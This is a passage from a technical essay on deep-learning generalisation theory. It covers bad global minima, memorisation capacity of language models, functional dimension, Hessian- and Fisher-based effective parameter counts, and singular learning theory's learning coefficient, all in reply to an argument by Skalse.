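These experiments show that bad functions exist, but they reach those functions by training on wrong labels. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, found that training on correct labels alone can also end at such functions. If it never did, one might call them irrelevant in practice. They first made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels in each copy, gave every copy a random label and trained a network to memorise them. They then trained the same network on the correct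 labels, starting from the resulting weights.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 reached 100% training accuracy from both the random weights and the memorising ones, but its test accuracy was 84.8% from the random start and 56.0% from the memorising start. During the final training, the weights moved only about 20% of their own size from the memorising start, compared with about 95% from a random start. Training seems to have changed the memorising network just enough to fit the correct labels.

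Of the published experiments in which the last stage of training uses only correct labels, this is the closest to Skalse's. It differs from his in that the random labels were on the training images, and the network was never trained on the test images. That may be why it still did much better than guessing.

Liu and colleagues could also remove the effect of the bad start. When they added data augmentation (random crops and flips), a penalty on large weights, and momentum, which carries part of each training step over into the next, test accuracy was 95.3% from either start. Momentum alone brought the two results to 89.2% and 89.0%, while the weight penalty alone left a gap of about four points. All these runs used the same architecture, with the same functional dimension, but training selected different exact fits. The results also suggest that the architecture doesn't determine the bias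 towards good functions, since plain training didn't overcome a bad start.

Huang and colleagues deliberately trained a network to generalise badly. They used a dataset of house-number photographs that has 531,000 extra images beyond its training and test sets, and trained a ResNet-18 to classify the training images correctly and the extra images incorrectly. It reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 28.2% on the test set. Ordinary training from the same initial weights also reached 100% on the training set, but 97.1% on the test set. On a small two-class problem, they found solutions that generalise badly close to every point they tried along the path of ordinary training, so distance doesn't explain why ordinary training fails to reach them.

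In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) repeated this kind of test on MNIST, the dataset in Skalse's example. They trained networks on 6,000 correctly labelled digits plus varying numbers of wrongly labelled ones. These networks fitted the correct labels but generalised worse than normally trained ones, and usually occupied a much smaller volume of parameter space. Bad functions can therefore far outnumber good ones and still be harder to find.

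### How much a network can memorise

The random-label test shows whether a network can memorise a particular dataset, while recent work on language models measures how much they can memorise in total. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with the GPT-2 design on sequences of 64 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to encode the sequences using the model's predictions. The saving compared with 704 bits per sequence is the amount the model has memorised. As they enlarged the dataset, the total saving rose and then levelled off, and they took the maximum as the model's capacity.

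The capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter for models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and it hardly depended on depth. At the same width, one-layer models stored 3.61 bits per parameter and eight-layer models stored 3.49. Training doesn't seem to produce weights like the specially constructed ones that make the VC dimension grow with depth.

The figure varies with the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier estimates for language models as 2 to 4 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model, in this case Qwen2.5-1.5B. That is a lower bound, partly because the measure ignores sequences the adapter has only partly learned. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found only 0.785 bits per parameter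 in small transformers that had to memorise random labels.

Even the lowest of these figures supports Skalse. At 0.785 bits per parameter, his 500,000-parameter network could store about 392,000 bits. Random labels for his 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images would take about 199,000 bits, and correct training labels should take fewer. The estimate assumes that fully connected networks store about as much per parameter as small transformers, which none of these studies checked. The random-label results don't contradict that assumption, because the smallest network in the table had to store only about 0.14 bits per parameter.

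The capacity figures provide a second measure of redundancy. Morris and colleagues used 16-bit parameters, so only between a fifth and a quarter of the bits in a parameter held memorised data. By this measure, the reduction is roughly a factor of four, which is far more than the symmetries account for but far less than the factor of a thousand or more that the classical bound would need.

Large language models are a different case, because they often have too much training data to memorise. Morris and colleagues consider a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. Such a model isn't overparameterised, and the classical bound for a finite collection of functions is much tighter for it. With 16-bit parameters and 15 trillion independent examples, the bound on the gap would be about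 8 percentage points. But tokens in the same document are far from independent. If we count each stretch of 1,000 tokens as one example, the bound rises to about 240 percentage points and is vacuous again.

Part of Skalse's argument still applies to these models. A million random test tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 would take 11 million bits to memorise, about 0.04% of the model's capacity. So a model could probably do nearly as well as the original on the training text and fail completely on those tokens. The number of available functions therefore wouldn't explain why the trained model does well on a test set of this size, even though the model can't memorise everything.

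### Does running out of room cause generalisation?

In experiments by Morris and colleagues, double descent began when the dataset became too large for the model to memorise. They propose that a model that can't store each example separately has to share information between examples, and so learns general patterns. If so, a small function space would matter for generalisation, but only in models that are small relative to their data.

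Song and Ye tested a related idea on division modulo a prime number, a task for which a network can either learn the exact rule or memorise the answers. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the possible problems and tested them on the rest. For the prime 113, the training answers amount to about 43,000 bits, so a network that stores 0.785 bits per parameter needs about 55,000 parameters to memorise them.

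Many networks with more than enough capacity to memorise the training answers still learned the rule straight away. If limited capacity were what made networks generalise, these networks should have memorised first. Only larger networks memorised the training answers first and did well on new problems later, a pattern called grokking.

Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and learning the rule. They measured how long each network took to learn the division rule, and how long it took to memorise random labels with the same number of bits. As networks grew, memorising sped up more than learning the rule did, and the size at which memorising became quicker roughly predicted where grokking began. Limited capacity may push some models towards general patterns, but these networks didn't need that limit to learn the rule. Their behaviour depended on which solution training reached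 first, which again points to selection among the available functions.

### Low dimension at the trained solution

Skalse's argument is strong against the claim that the architecture can express too few functions to overfit, but it doesn't count against the claim that trained networks end up at parameter settings with low functional dimension. The random-label test shows that some settings give functions that generalise badly. Those settings could all have high functional dimension, while the ones that training finds on real data have low functional dimension.

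A commenter under Skalse's post gave an example of how this might work. A ReLU network with one input computes a line with bends. If two neighbouring pieces have the same slope, the bend between them disappears, and its position can shift along the combined piece without changing the function. A simple function needs few visible bends, so it leaves more of them free to shift than a function that memorises random labels. Measures taken at the solution can at least distinguish these cases. On subsets of CIFAR-10, Neyshabur and colleagues found that four measures based on the size of the trained weights were always higher after training on random labels than on true ones.

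However, accepting this version of the hypothesis means accepting Skalse's main point. If the architecture contains both kinds of solution, an inductive bias has to lead training to the low-dimensional kind. Low dimension would then describe the solutions that the bias favours, and this would replace the claim that the network has no worse solutions available.

A low dimension also does not guarantee generalisation by itself. For example, a classifier that takes a number x and outputs the sign of sin(ax) has a single parameter, a, yet it can produce every possible labelling of as many points as we like, if the points are at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. To find the a for a given labelling, we start with 1, add 10^i for each point i that should be negative, and multiply the total by π.

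For example, a = (1 + 10 + 1,000)π = 1,011π labels the first three points negative, positive and negative. The three values of ax are 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π. Since the sine repeats every 2π, these have the same sines as 1.1π, 0.11π and 1.011π, which are negative, positive and negative. The same method works for any number of points, so the VC dimension of this one-parameter family is infinite and the classical bound gives no guarantee, however much data there is.

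The trick works by storing the labels in the digits of a, so every extra point needs another digit. A 16-bit parameter has only 65,536 values, so it can't produce all the labellings of more than 16 points. ReLU networks are less extreme than the sine even with unlimited precision, because Bartlett and colleagues showed that their VC dimension is bounded in terms of the number of parameters and the depth. So a low dimension could support a generalisation guarantee if it came with a limit on precision or on how intricately the function varies with the parameters.

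Trained transformers seem to make little use of extra digits. When Morris and colleagues switched from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters, average capacity rose only about 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. A model that stored labels the way the sine classifier does would have roughly doubled its capacity.

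## Counting the directions that the data determine

A measure of dimension can distinguish a network that learned real digits from one that memorised random labels only if it depends on the trained parameters. It should probably also depend on the data, since a digit classifier never receives most of its possible inputs. The batch functional dimension depends on both, because it is the rank of the Jacobian at one parameter setting on one fixed set of inputs.

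Bona-Pellissier and colleagues illustrate it with a single hidden neuron, f(x) = b·ReLU(ax + c) + d, and the inputs 0, 1 and 2. The network has four parameters, and rescaling makes one of them redundant, so the rank is at most 3. Its value depends on which inputs switch the neuron on:

- If none do, all three outputs equal d, and the rank is 1.
- If only 0 or only 2 does, that output can move freely while the other two stay equal, and the rank is 2.
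- If two neighbouring inputs do, all three outputs can move independently, and the rank is 3.
- If all three do, the outputs lie on a straight line with an adjustable slope and height, and the rank is 2.

They prove that the same holds for any fully connected ReLU network. The rank depends only on which neurons are on for which inputs, except on a set of parameter settings with zero volume.

We have reason to expect training to lower the rank, because when the rank equals the number of outputs, a small step can move the outputs in any direction and so reduce any squared error that isn't already zero. When a network can't match its targets exactly, its best fit must therefore have a rank below the number of outputs (leaving aside settings where a neuron is exactly at its switching point). Suppose the targets for inputs 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 0. One neuron can't produce a peak in the middle,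 so its best fits are ½, ½, 0 and the mirror image, both of which have rank 2.

Classifiers are always in this position, because the usual loss reaches zero only if the network gives the correct label a probability of exactly 1, which its output layer can't do. But the argument rules out only the highest possible rank. To explain larger reductions in rank, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues offer an invented picture in which the low-rank outputs lie along the edges of the reachable set, and a target outside the set would pull the network towards those edges. They support this picture with experiments.

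### Measurements on handwritten digits

The networks in these experiments had 784 inputs, three hidden layers of w neurons and ten outputs. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues trained them on 6,000 MNIST digits and computed the rank on the training images, on 20,000 test images, and on 20,000 or 40,000 images of random noise. The rank on the noise images estimates the functional dimension over all inputs, which cannot exceed the number of parameters minus 3w.

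They first varied w from 1 to 85, which gave networks of 809 to 82,205 parameters. Networks with w = 12 (9,862 parameters) or more made no training errors, yet the test error kept falling, from 10.1% at w = 12 to 5.8% at w = 85. The rank was nearly always at its maximum on noise images, but it was lower on digits and grew more and more slowly as the networks widened. The ranks on training and test images were almost equal up to w = 25 (21,185 parameters), but in wider networks the rank was lower on the training images than on the test images.

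Some of this pattern has nothing to do with training. The Jacobian on the training images has 60,000 rows, from ten outputs on each of 6,000 images, so its rank can't exceed 60,000. The maximum rank over all inputs passes that limit at w = 65. Some pixels near the border are also black in every digit, so the weights attached to them can't affect the outputs. But the row limit doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the ranks on training and test images began to differ at less than half that width, and growth in rank also slowed on the test images, where the limit is 200,000.

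Following one network through training removes both complications, because the images and the architecture stay the same. With w = 30, the network has 25,720 parameters and a maximum rank of 25,630. The rank on noise images started at this maximum and fell about 3%, to 24,769, after 3,000 passes through the data. This was one of the larger drops; in most runs the final value was at or very near the maximum. The rank on the training images fell steadily throughout, and the rank on the test images fell more gradually. Most of the improvement in test error came within 80 passes, and the training error reached zero at 120, so much of the later fall in rank came with only small gains on new digits.

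They then made the task harder in two ways. The first was to add random noise to the images. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly, but the test error rose, and so did the rank on the training images, which came close to its maximum at the highest noise levels. The rise in rank is weak evidence about the learned function, because noise also gives nonzero values to pixels that were always black, so the weights on those pixels start to affect the output.

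Randomising the labels gives a cleaner comparison because it leaves the images unchanged. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues randomised up to 4,500 of the 6,000 labels and trained each network until it fitted them all. At w = 30, the test error rose from 8% to 73%. The ranks on training and test images rose clearly over the first 500 random labels, then stayed roughly level while the test error kept climbing. At w = 50 and w = 60, the ranks increased more clearly, especially on the training images. The ranks therefore rose as the redundancy hypothesis predicts, but not in proportion to the test error.

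The rank is also large. By the rough classical formula, 6,000 images guarantee a generalisation gap of at most 0.1 only if the dimension is about 60 or less. The smallest network that fitted the training data had a maximum rank of 9,826, and the ranks of small networks on digits were not far below their maximum.

### What a guarantee would need

We can't simply put the batch functional dimension into the classical formula. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues write that the formal connection to the generalisation gap is still missing. They prove that the functional dimension at a given parameter setting is a lower bound on a local complexity measure related to the VC dimension, but a guarantee requires an upper bound. A lower bound only shows that the functions near the solution have at least a certain flexibility.

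Grigsby and Lindsey (2024) give upper and lower bounds in *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension*. The persistent pseudodimension is a VC dimension for the immediate neighbourhood of one parameter setting. It is the largest number of inputs on which arbitrarily small changes to the parameters can produce every combination of increases and decreases in the output.

The lower bound holds because a functional dimension of r means that r inputs have linearly independent rows in the Jacobian. Small parameter changes can then move the outputs for these inputs up or down independently, so all 2^r combinations occur.

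An upper bound is harder to prove, and some models have none. The classifier based on sin(ax) has one parameter and a functional dimension of 1, but its persistent pseudodimension is infinite. At inputs far enough from zero, a tiny change in a moves the sine through many cycles, so the right tiny change can produce any combination of labels. ReLU networks can't do this because, for any one input, their output is a polynomial in the parameters on each of finitely many pieces of parameter space. Grigsby and Lindsey prove an upper bound for ReLU networks with one output, at all parameter settings outside a set of zero volume. The bound uses the same Jacobian, with its entries treated as formal polynomials. They conjecture that the upper and lower bounds coincide, which would make the functional dimension equal to the persistent pseudodimension.

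They leave generalisation bounds to later work. Such a bound would have to allow for the fact that the neighbourhood where training ends depends on the data.

### A soft count

Rank also ignores how much each direction changes the outputs. A direction that changes them by one part in a million counts as much as one that changes every prediction. Software that computes a rank has to treat very small values as zero, so even this count depends on a cut-off.

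A softer count uses the curvature of the training loss. The Hessian is the table of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each pair of parameters. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue λ is the curvature along one of them. At a minimum, moving a small distance t in that direction raises the loss by about λt²/2. The effective number of parameters is then

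N = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + z),

where z is a positive constant that serves as a threshold. A direction with λ far above z adds nearly 1 to the count, and one with λ far below z adds nearly 0. For eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 with z = 1, the terms are about 0.99, 0.91, 0.5, 0.09 and 0.01, and N is 2.5. The rank is 5.

If a network fits its targets exactly under squared error, the Hessian of its loss is JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian on the training inputs. The number of nonzero eigenvalues then equals the batch functional dimension, so N can't exceed that dimension.

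In 1992 the physicist David MacKay used this formula to count how many of a neural network's parameters the data had determined (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020, *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*). Suppose that before seeing any data we describe our uncertainty about each parameter by a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1/z. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, the data shrink the variance along a direction with curvature λ to 1/(λ + z), which removes a fraction λ/(λ + z) of the original variance. With z = 1, the data remove about 99% of the variance along a direction with curvature 100, and about 1% along a direction with curvature 0.01. N is the sum of these fractions. For a neural network the calculation is only approximate, because it replaces the true shape of the loss with a bowl around one solution.

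Ridge regression leads to the same sum. It fits a linear model by minimising the squared error plus z times the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty multiplies the fitted coefficient along each eigenvector by λ/(λ + z). Statisticians measure the fit's degrees of freedom by adding up how far each fitted value moves per unit change in its own observation, and the total is N. The formulas agree because the ridge solution is also the most probable setting of the coefficients under the bell-curve assumption (with noise of variance 1).

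In this linear setting, the count N determines a generalisation gap. Maddox and colleagues restate a theorem of Dobriban and Wager that the expected squared error on new measurements at the same n inputs is 1 + N/n when the model is correct, the coefficients really come from the assumed bell curve and the noise has variance 1. A short calculation gives an expected training error of 1 − N/n, so the gap is 2N/n. With N = 2.5 and 50 measurements, the gap is 0.1. The number of parameters affects the gap only through N.

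But a small generalisation gap requires N to be well below the number of data points, not just the number of parameters. A linear model with k parameters and n < k data points has at least k − n directions in which moving the parameters doesn't change the training predictions, so N can't exceed n, even if the labels are pure noise.

### Double descent, width and depth

No such theorem covers deep networks, so Maddox and colleagues tested whether N correlates with their performance. In the main experiment, they trained ResNet18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Each network made 200 passes through the data, with images randomly cropped and flipped and large weights penalised. They computed the Hessian on the training data without the crops and flips.

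The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries. They therefore used the Lanczos method, which estimates the largest eigenvalues from products of the Hessian with vectors, without forming the full matrix. They ran it for 100 steps, which gave about 100 eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue adds less than 1 to the count, so the count is below about 100 whatever the size of the network.

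As the networks widened, the test loss fell, rose and fell again. Once the training loss was close to zero, N rose and fell with the test loss. It was high for networks that could only just fit the data, and it fell as they grew wider. In Maddox and colleagues' explanation, a network at this threshold fits only if its parameters take precise values, so the loss is steep in many directions. A wider network can fit the data in many more ways, including flatter ones, and flat regions take up more of the parameter space, so training finds them more easily.

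Test error, unlike test loss, showed double descent only after they randomised 20% of the labels, and N followed test error in that case too. They found the same pattern in a linear model fitted to 200 data points, with 20 informative features and a growing number of pure noise features.

A second experiment varied both the width and the depth of convolutional networks on CIFAR-100. Networks with the same number of parameters could differ widely in test loss. Wide, shallow networks reached a low training loss but had a high test loss and a high N, while deeper ones had a lower test loss and a lower N. This is better evidence than the first experiment, which varied only width. When only one quantity varies and test loss falls steadily as it increases, any other measure that also falls steadily will correlate well with test loss.

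They compared N with other measures of complexity. The path-norm is the square root of the sum of the network's outputs when every weight is squared and every input is 1. Sharpness is high if a little random noise in the weights raises the training error by 0.1. A variant of sharpness scales the noise to the size of each weight. The table gives each measure's correlation with the generalisation gap among networks with a training loss below 0.1.

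| Measure | ResNet18, varying width | Same, 20% random labels | Convolutional networks, varying width and depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of parameters, N | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Logarithm of path-norm | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Path-norm | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Sharpness, noise scaled to weights | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Sharpness | −0.86 | 0.78 | −0.89 |

N beats every measure except the logarithm of the path-norm, which does better in two of the three columns. Maddox and colleagues still prefer N, because the logarithm is sensitive to details such as the sizes of the networks compared, and because N comes with an explanation of why a model should generalise. That explanation depends on what happens in the flat directions.

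### Do the flat directions matter on new data?

A direction can be flat on the training images and still change predictions on other images. If that were common, a low N would mean only that the training data left many predictions undetermined. Maddox and colleagues trained a network with 2,181 parameters to separate two classes of points in the plane, and computed all of its eigenvectors. A step of length 0.1 within the three steepest directions changed the boundary between the classes substantially. Moving within the 500 flattest directions did not change the label of any point, even with a step of length 10, about half the length of the weight vector.

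They ran a similar test on a convolutional network with about 62,000 parameters trained on CIFAR-10. Even after large random steps that avoided the 200 steepest directions, the network gave more than 99% of both training and test images the same label as before. This supports the local form of the redundancy hypothesis, because most directions seem to have almost no effect on the function, even away from the training data.

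However, the steps were random, and a random step in a space of thousands of dimensions moves very little along any particular direction, so a few harmful directions could go unnoticed. Some short steps do lead to much worse functions, such as the bad solutions that Huang and colleagues found close to the path of ordinary training.

### How much the count depends on conventions

N depends on the threshold z. For the five eigenvalues above, N is 2.5 with z = 1, about 1.5 with z = 10 and about 3.5 with z = 0.1. Averaging the loss over 50,000 examples instead of summing it divides every eigenvalue by 50,000, which has the same effect on N as multiplying z by 50,000.

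In the Bayesian reading, z describes the uncertainty before training, so its value is not arbitrary. Maddox and colleagues estimate that their penalty on large weights corresponds to a variance of about 1,000, which would make z about 0.001 and raise N in the example to 4.9. They used a threshold of 5 in a linear experiment and report that other values gave the same qualitative pattern. Rankings between models may therefore be more reliable than N itself, though changing the threshold can in principle reverse a ranking.

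A low threshold also makes it risky to leave out the small eigenvalues. A million eigenvalues of 0.001 would add about 1,000 to N with z = 1, and half a million with z = 0.001. Maddox and colleagues say the eigenvalues they omitted contribute negligibly. As a check, they computed every eigenvalue for networks of up to 6,000 parameters on a problem with two interlocking spirals. N again rose and fell with the test loss as they added layers.

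N can also fall simply because a network becomes more confident in its predictions. If a two-class network gives the correct label a probability p, each example's main contribution to the Hessian is proportional to p(1 − p). When p rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, this factor falls from about 0.01 to 0.0001, although no predicted label changes. Maddox and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting their claims to networks with comparable training loss, but a wide network may still be more confident than a narrow one when both have a training loss below 0.1.

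The most serious objection is that rescaling a network's weights can change N without changing the function the network computes. Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that such rescaling can make a ReLU network's loss sharper. For example, when the network f(x) = abx exactly fits a single training input x = 1 with target 0.06, its Hessian has eigenvalues a² + b² and 0. With weights of 0.2 and 0.3, the larger eigenvalue is 0.13, and N is 0.12 for z = 1. With weights of 0.001 and 60, the larger eigenvalue is 3,600, and N is almost exactly 1. The network computes the same function in both cases, so it must generalise equally well.

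The batch functional dimension is 1 at both settings, and Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that rescaling and reordering neurons never change it. They present this invariance as an advantage over flatness. But because the dimension is a rank, it ignores how much each direction matters, which was the reason for moving to a soft count.

Maddox and colleagues, who defend soft counts, accept that N depends on how one writes the parameters, and compare only models with the same parameterisation. This doesn't fully meet the objection, since the two settings of abx belong to the same model. A better reply is that ordinary training wouldn't produce weights of 0.001 and 60. A penalty on large weights favours the settings with the smallest a² + b² among those that compute the same function. In this example a² + b² is also the eigenvalue, so the penalty leads to the version with the lowest N. Training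 without a penalty isn't guaranteed to find that version.

A suitable definition can also remove the ambiguity. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues mention taking the lowest value over all equivalent settings, though this requires extra computation. One can also describe the network by quantities that rescaling can't change, such as the product of the weights along each path from input to output. For abx the only such product is ab, which is 0.06 at both settings. *What Survives of Path Norms?* (2026) argues that these path-based descriptions are more valuable than the path-norm, which it describes as too pessimistic a measure of complexity, and lists their uses in pruning and in recent generalisation bounds.

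### Letting the sample size set the threshold

More data can reveal finer differences between parameter settings, so a natural threshold would fall as the sample grows. Abbas, Sutter and colleagues build this into their measure in *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021). They replace the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small change in the parameters alters the model's predicted probabilities. Its eigenvalues are never negative, and a direction that leaves all the probabilities unchanged has an eigenvalue of zero.

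Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam’s Razor in Deep Learning*, use the rank of this matrix as a local dimension. For a classifier, if one averages over a fixed set of inputs, this rank is the batch functional dimension of the predicted probabilities. Abbas and colleagues instead define a soft count:

d(n) = 2 log(average of √det(I + κF)) / log κ, with κ = γn/(2π log n).

Here n is the number of training examples, I is the identity matrix and γ is a constant of at most 1. F is the Fisher matrix, rescaled so that its eigenvalues average 1. The global version averages over the whole parameter space, and the local version over a small ball around the trained parameters, of radius greater than 1/√n.

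If F is nearly constant within the ball, the formula reduces to the sum of log(1 + κλ)/log κ over the eigenvalues λ of F. Directions with λ well below 1/κ add almost nothing, so 1/κ plays the part of the threshold z, and it falls as n grows. Scaling the five example eigenvalues to average 1 and setting γ = 1 gives these counts:

| Training examples | Effective dimension |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 |
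| 50,000 | 2.9 |
| 1 million | 3.4 |
| 1 billion | 4.0 |

The count approaches the rank, 5, extremely slowly. In general, the global version converges to the highest rank that the Fisher matrix reaches anywhere in parameter space. With unlimited data, it would therefore again be a count for the whole architecture, which for ReLU networks is close to the number of parameters.

Abbas and colleagues prove a bound on the generalisation error in terms of the local version of their measure, a formal link to generalisation that the batch functional dimension lacks. They also report that this measure fell along with the generalisation error as networks grew, and that both rose when they randomised the training labels. Maddox and colleagues had seen a similar double descent pattern in preliminary experiments with the Fisher matrix. Datres, Leonardi and colleagues (2024), in *A two-scale Complexity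 Measure for Deep Learning Models*, developed a later version that also bounds the generalisation error, and a layer-by-layer approximation for large networks. In their simulations, though, the correlation they highlight is with the training error rather than the generalisation gap.

The measure that Abbas and colleagues call scale invariant can change when individual neurons are rescaled. Making the eigenvalues average 1 cancels only changes that multiply the whole Fisher matrix by a constant. Suppose a model consists of two separate copies of abx, each with its own input and output, and each copy gives the Fisher matrix one nonzero eigenvalue, a² + b². With weights of 0.2 and 0.3 in both copies and 50,000 examples, the local count is about 2.2 (with finitely many examples, it can exceed the matrix's rank, which is 2). Changing one copy's weights to 0.001 and 60 leaves the function the same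 but makes that copy's eigenvalue far larger than the other's, and the count drops to about 1.2.

The Hessian and the Fisher matrix can also miss weight changes that affect the loss, because both describe only the effect of very small steps. Suppose the target for abx is zero, the loss is a²b²/2, and training ends at a = b = 0. The Hessian there is zero, so N is zero, even though moving both weights together raises the loss. Half the Hessian's rank therefore gives only a lower bound on the learning coefficient, the measure of effective dimension in singular learning theory.

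## Singular learning theory: effective dimension from the shape of the loss

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures effective dimension using a volume instead of derivatives at one point. The volume is that of the region of parameter settings whose expected loss is within t of the minimum. The rate at which this volume shrinks as t falls towards zero gives the effective dimension.

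Let K(w) be the amount by which the expected loss at w exceeds the minimum, and let V(t) be the volume of the region where K(w) ≤ t. Watanabe showed that if K is analytic (near every point it equals a convergent power series), then for small t

V(t) ≈ c·t^λ·(log 1/t)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT. Three small examples cover the main possibilities; Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, works through the second.

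- If K = w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of radius √t with area πt. So λ = 1 and m = 1.
- If K = w₁²w₂² on the square from −1 to 1, the region is a cross around the two axes. Its area is 4√t·(1 + ½ log(1/t)), so λ = ½ and m = 2.
- If K = w⁴, the region is an interval of length 2t^¼, so λ = ¼ and m = 1.

Lowering t from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ shrinks the disc by a factor of 10,000, the cross by about 55 and the interval by 10.

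Each parameter with an ordinary quadratic effect on the loss adds ½ to λ, so the effective number of parameters is 2λ. The three examples have 2, 1 and ½ effective parameters. If the best fit is a single point at the bottom of a bowl, as in the first example, the model is regular and λ is half the number of parameters. In a singular model, λ can be much smaller, because different parameters can give the same function or the bowl can be flat in some direction.

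Neural networks are singular. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) argue in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that λ is the correct way to count a network's effective parameters, and that large networks could not generalise well without singularities.

The learning coefficient also avoids the two problems that Hessian-based counts had with the model abx. With a target of zero, the loss around a = b = 0 has the shape of the second example, so the learning coefficient gives one effective parameter where the Hessian count gives none. With a target of 0.06, where rescaling the weights changed N, λ is ½ at both (0.2, 0.3) and (0.001, 60), because any smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ the same.

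### Free energy and Bayesian prediction

Watanabe's main theorems are about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives every parameter setting some weight, and multiplies each weight by the probability that the setting gives to the training data. The resulting weights form the posterior, and the learner uses them to average the predictions of all the settings instead of choosing one setting.

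The free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to n training examples, averaged over the prior. A low value means that the model as a whole predicted the data well. If the model can express the true distribution exactly, then

F_n = nS_n + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded,

where S_n is the average loss of the true distribution on the sample. The λ log n term comes from the volume. Settings with K well below 1/n fit the sample about as well as the truth does, while those with K well above 1/n lose nearly all their weight. The average is therefore roughly proportional to V(1/n), or n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1), and minus its logarithm gives the two middle terms.

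For a regular model with d parameters, the penalty is (d/2) log n, as in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard rule for comparing models. For Skalse's network, with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 digits, this comes to about 2.7 million. Perfect predictions of ten-class labels save at most 50,000 × log 10, or about 115,000, compared with guessing, so BIC would favour guessing however well the network fitted. Murfet and colleagues point out that this reasoning is mistaken because the derivation of BIC assumes a regular model. With λ log n as the penalty, the network could beat guessing if λ were below about 10,600.

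The same coefficient also determines the Bayesian learner's average excess loss on a new example, which is approximately λ/n. This is roughly how much the penalty grows with one more example, since λ log(n + 1) − λ log n ≈ λ/n. With 50,000 examples, an excess loss of 0.1 requires λ = 5,000, which is 10,000 effective parameters, or a fiftieth of the total. The classical bound required a reduction to about a thousandth, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because λ/n approximates an average log loss for large n, while the classical bound is a guarantee about error rates.

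A local version of the formula explains why, among solutions that fit equally well, the posterior increasingly favours those with lower coefficients as data accumulate. The free energy of a region around a solution w* is about nL_n(w*) + λ log n, where L_n is the training loss and λ is the local coefficient at w*. If the coefficients of two equally good fits differ by 10, ten times as much data multiplies the posterior odds in favour of the solution with the lower coefficient by 10¹⁰.

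A better fit can outweigh a higher coefficient, but only with enough data. Suppose the solution with the lower coefficient has a training loss 0.01 higher. Its disadvantage is then 0.01n and its advantage is 10 log n. Ignoring constants, the posterior favours this solution up to about 9,100 examples, where the two terms are equal, and then switches to the one with the lower loss. Researchers call such a switch a phase transition.

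The coefficient λ measures how fast the volume of good enough parameter settings shrinks as the tolerated loss falls. Halving the tolerated loss divides the volume by about 2^λ, so specifying a good enough setting takes about λ more bits. Murfet rejected the reading of λ as the size of a region in the comments under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. A region's total volume affects only the bounded remainder. This is one difference from the rival view that the total volume each function occupies is what matters.

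### How far the theorems apply to ordinary training

Ordinary training returns one parameter setting, and λ/n generally underestimates its excess loss. According to Murfet and colleagues, the excess loss of the single best-fitting setting is about C/n, where C usually exceeds λ in a singular model. They compared predictions from a single setting with averaged predictions in four small networks, averaging over sampled values of the last two layers and keeping the earlier layers fixed. Averaging lowered the measured slope of the excess loss against 1/n by 9% to 58%.

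According to Levine, a central open question is whether gradient descent prefers the same solutions as the posterior. Skalse isn't troubled by this, because he thinks gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in practice. Murfet, who defends the theory, suspects that the two differ more than Skalse believes.

Skalse is more worried about the limit of infinite data. He doubts that the points where valleys of low loss cross will dominate the posterior in practice. The second example above supports him to some extent. Every point on the two axes has λ = ½, and only the crossing has multiplicity 2. The central square from −0.1 to 0.1 contains about 42% of the region at t = 10⁻⁶, 55% at t = 10⁻⁸ and 69% at t = 10⁻¹². Since n examples correspond to a tolerance of about 1/n, almost a third of the region would lie outside the square even with a trillion examples. The region concentrates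 around the crossing much faster when λ itself is lower there.

### Wide networks that learn narrow functions

Calculating λ exactly requires simplifying the singularities of K by algebraic changes of coordinates, which is feasible only for small models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound on λ for networks with one hidden layer (the three layers include the input and output) when the true function needs only some of the hidden neurons. For tanh networks with one input, the bound equals the exact values that Miki Aoyagi found in 2009.

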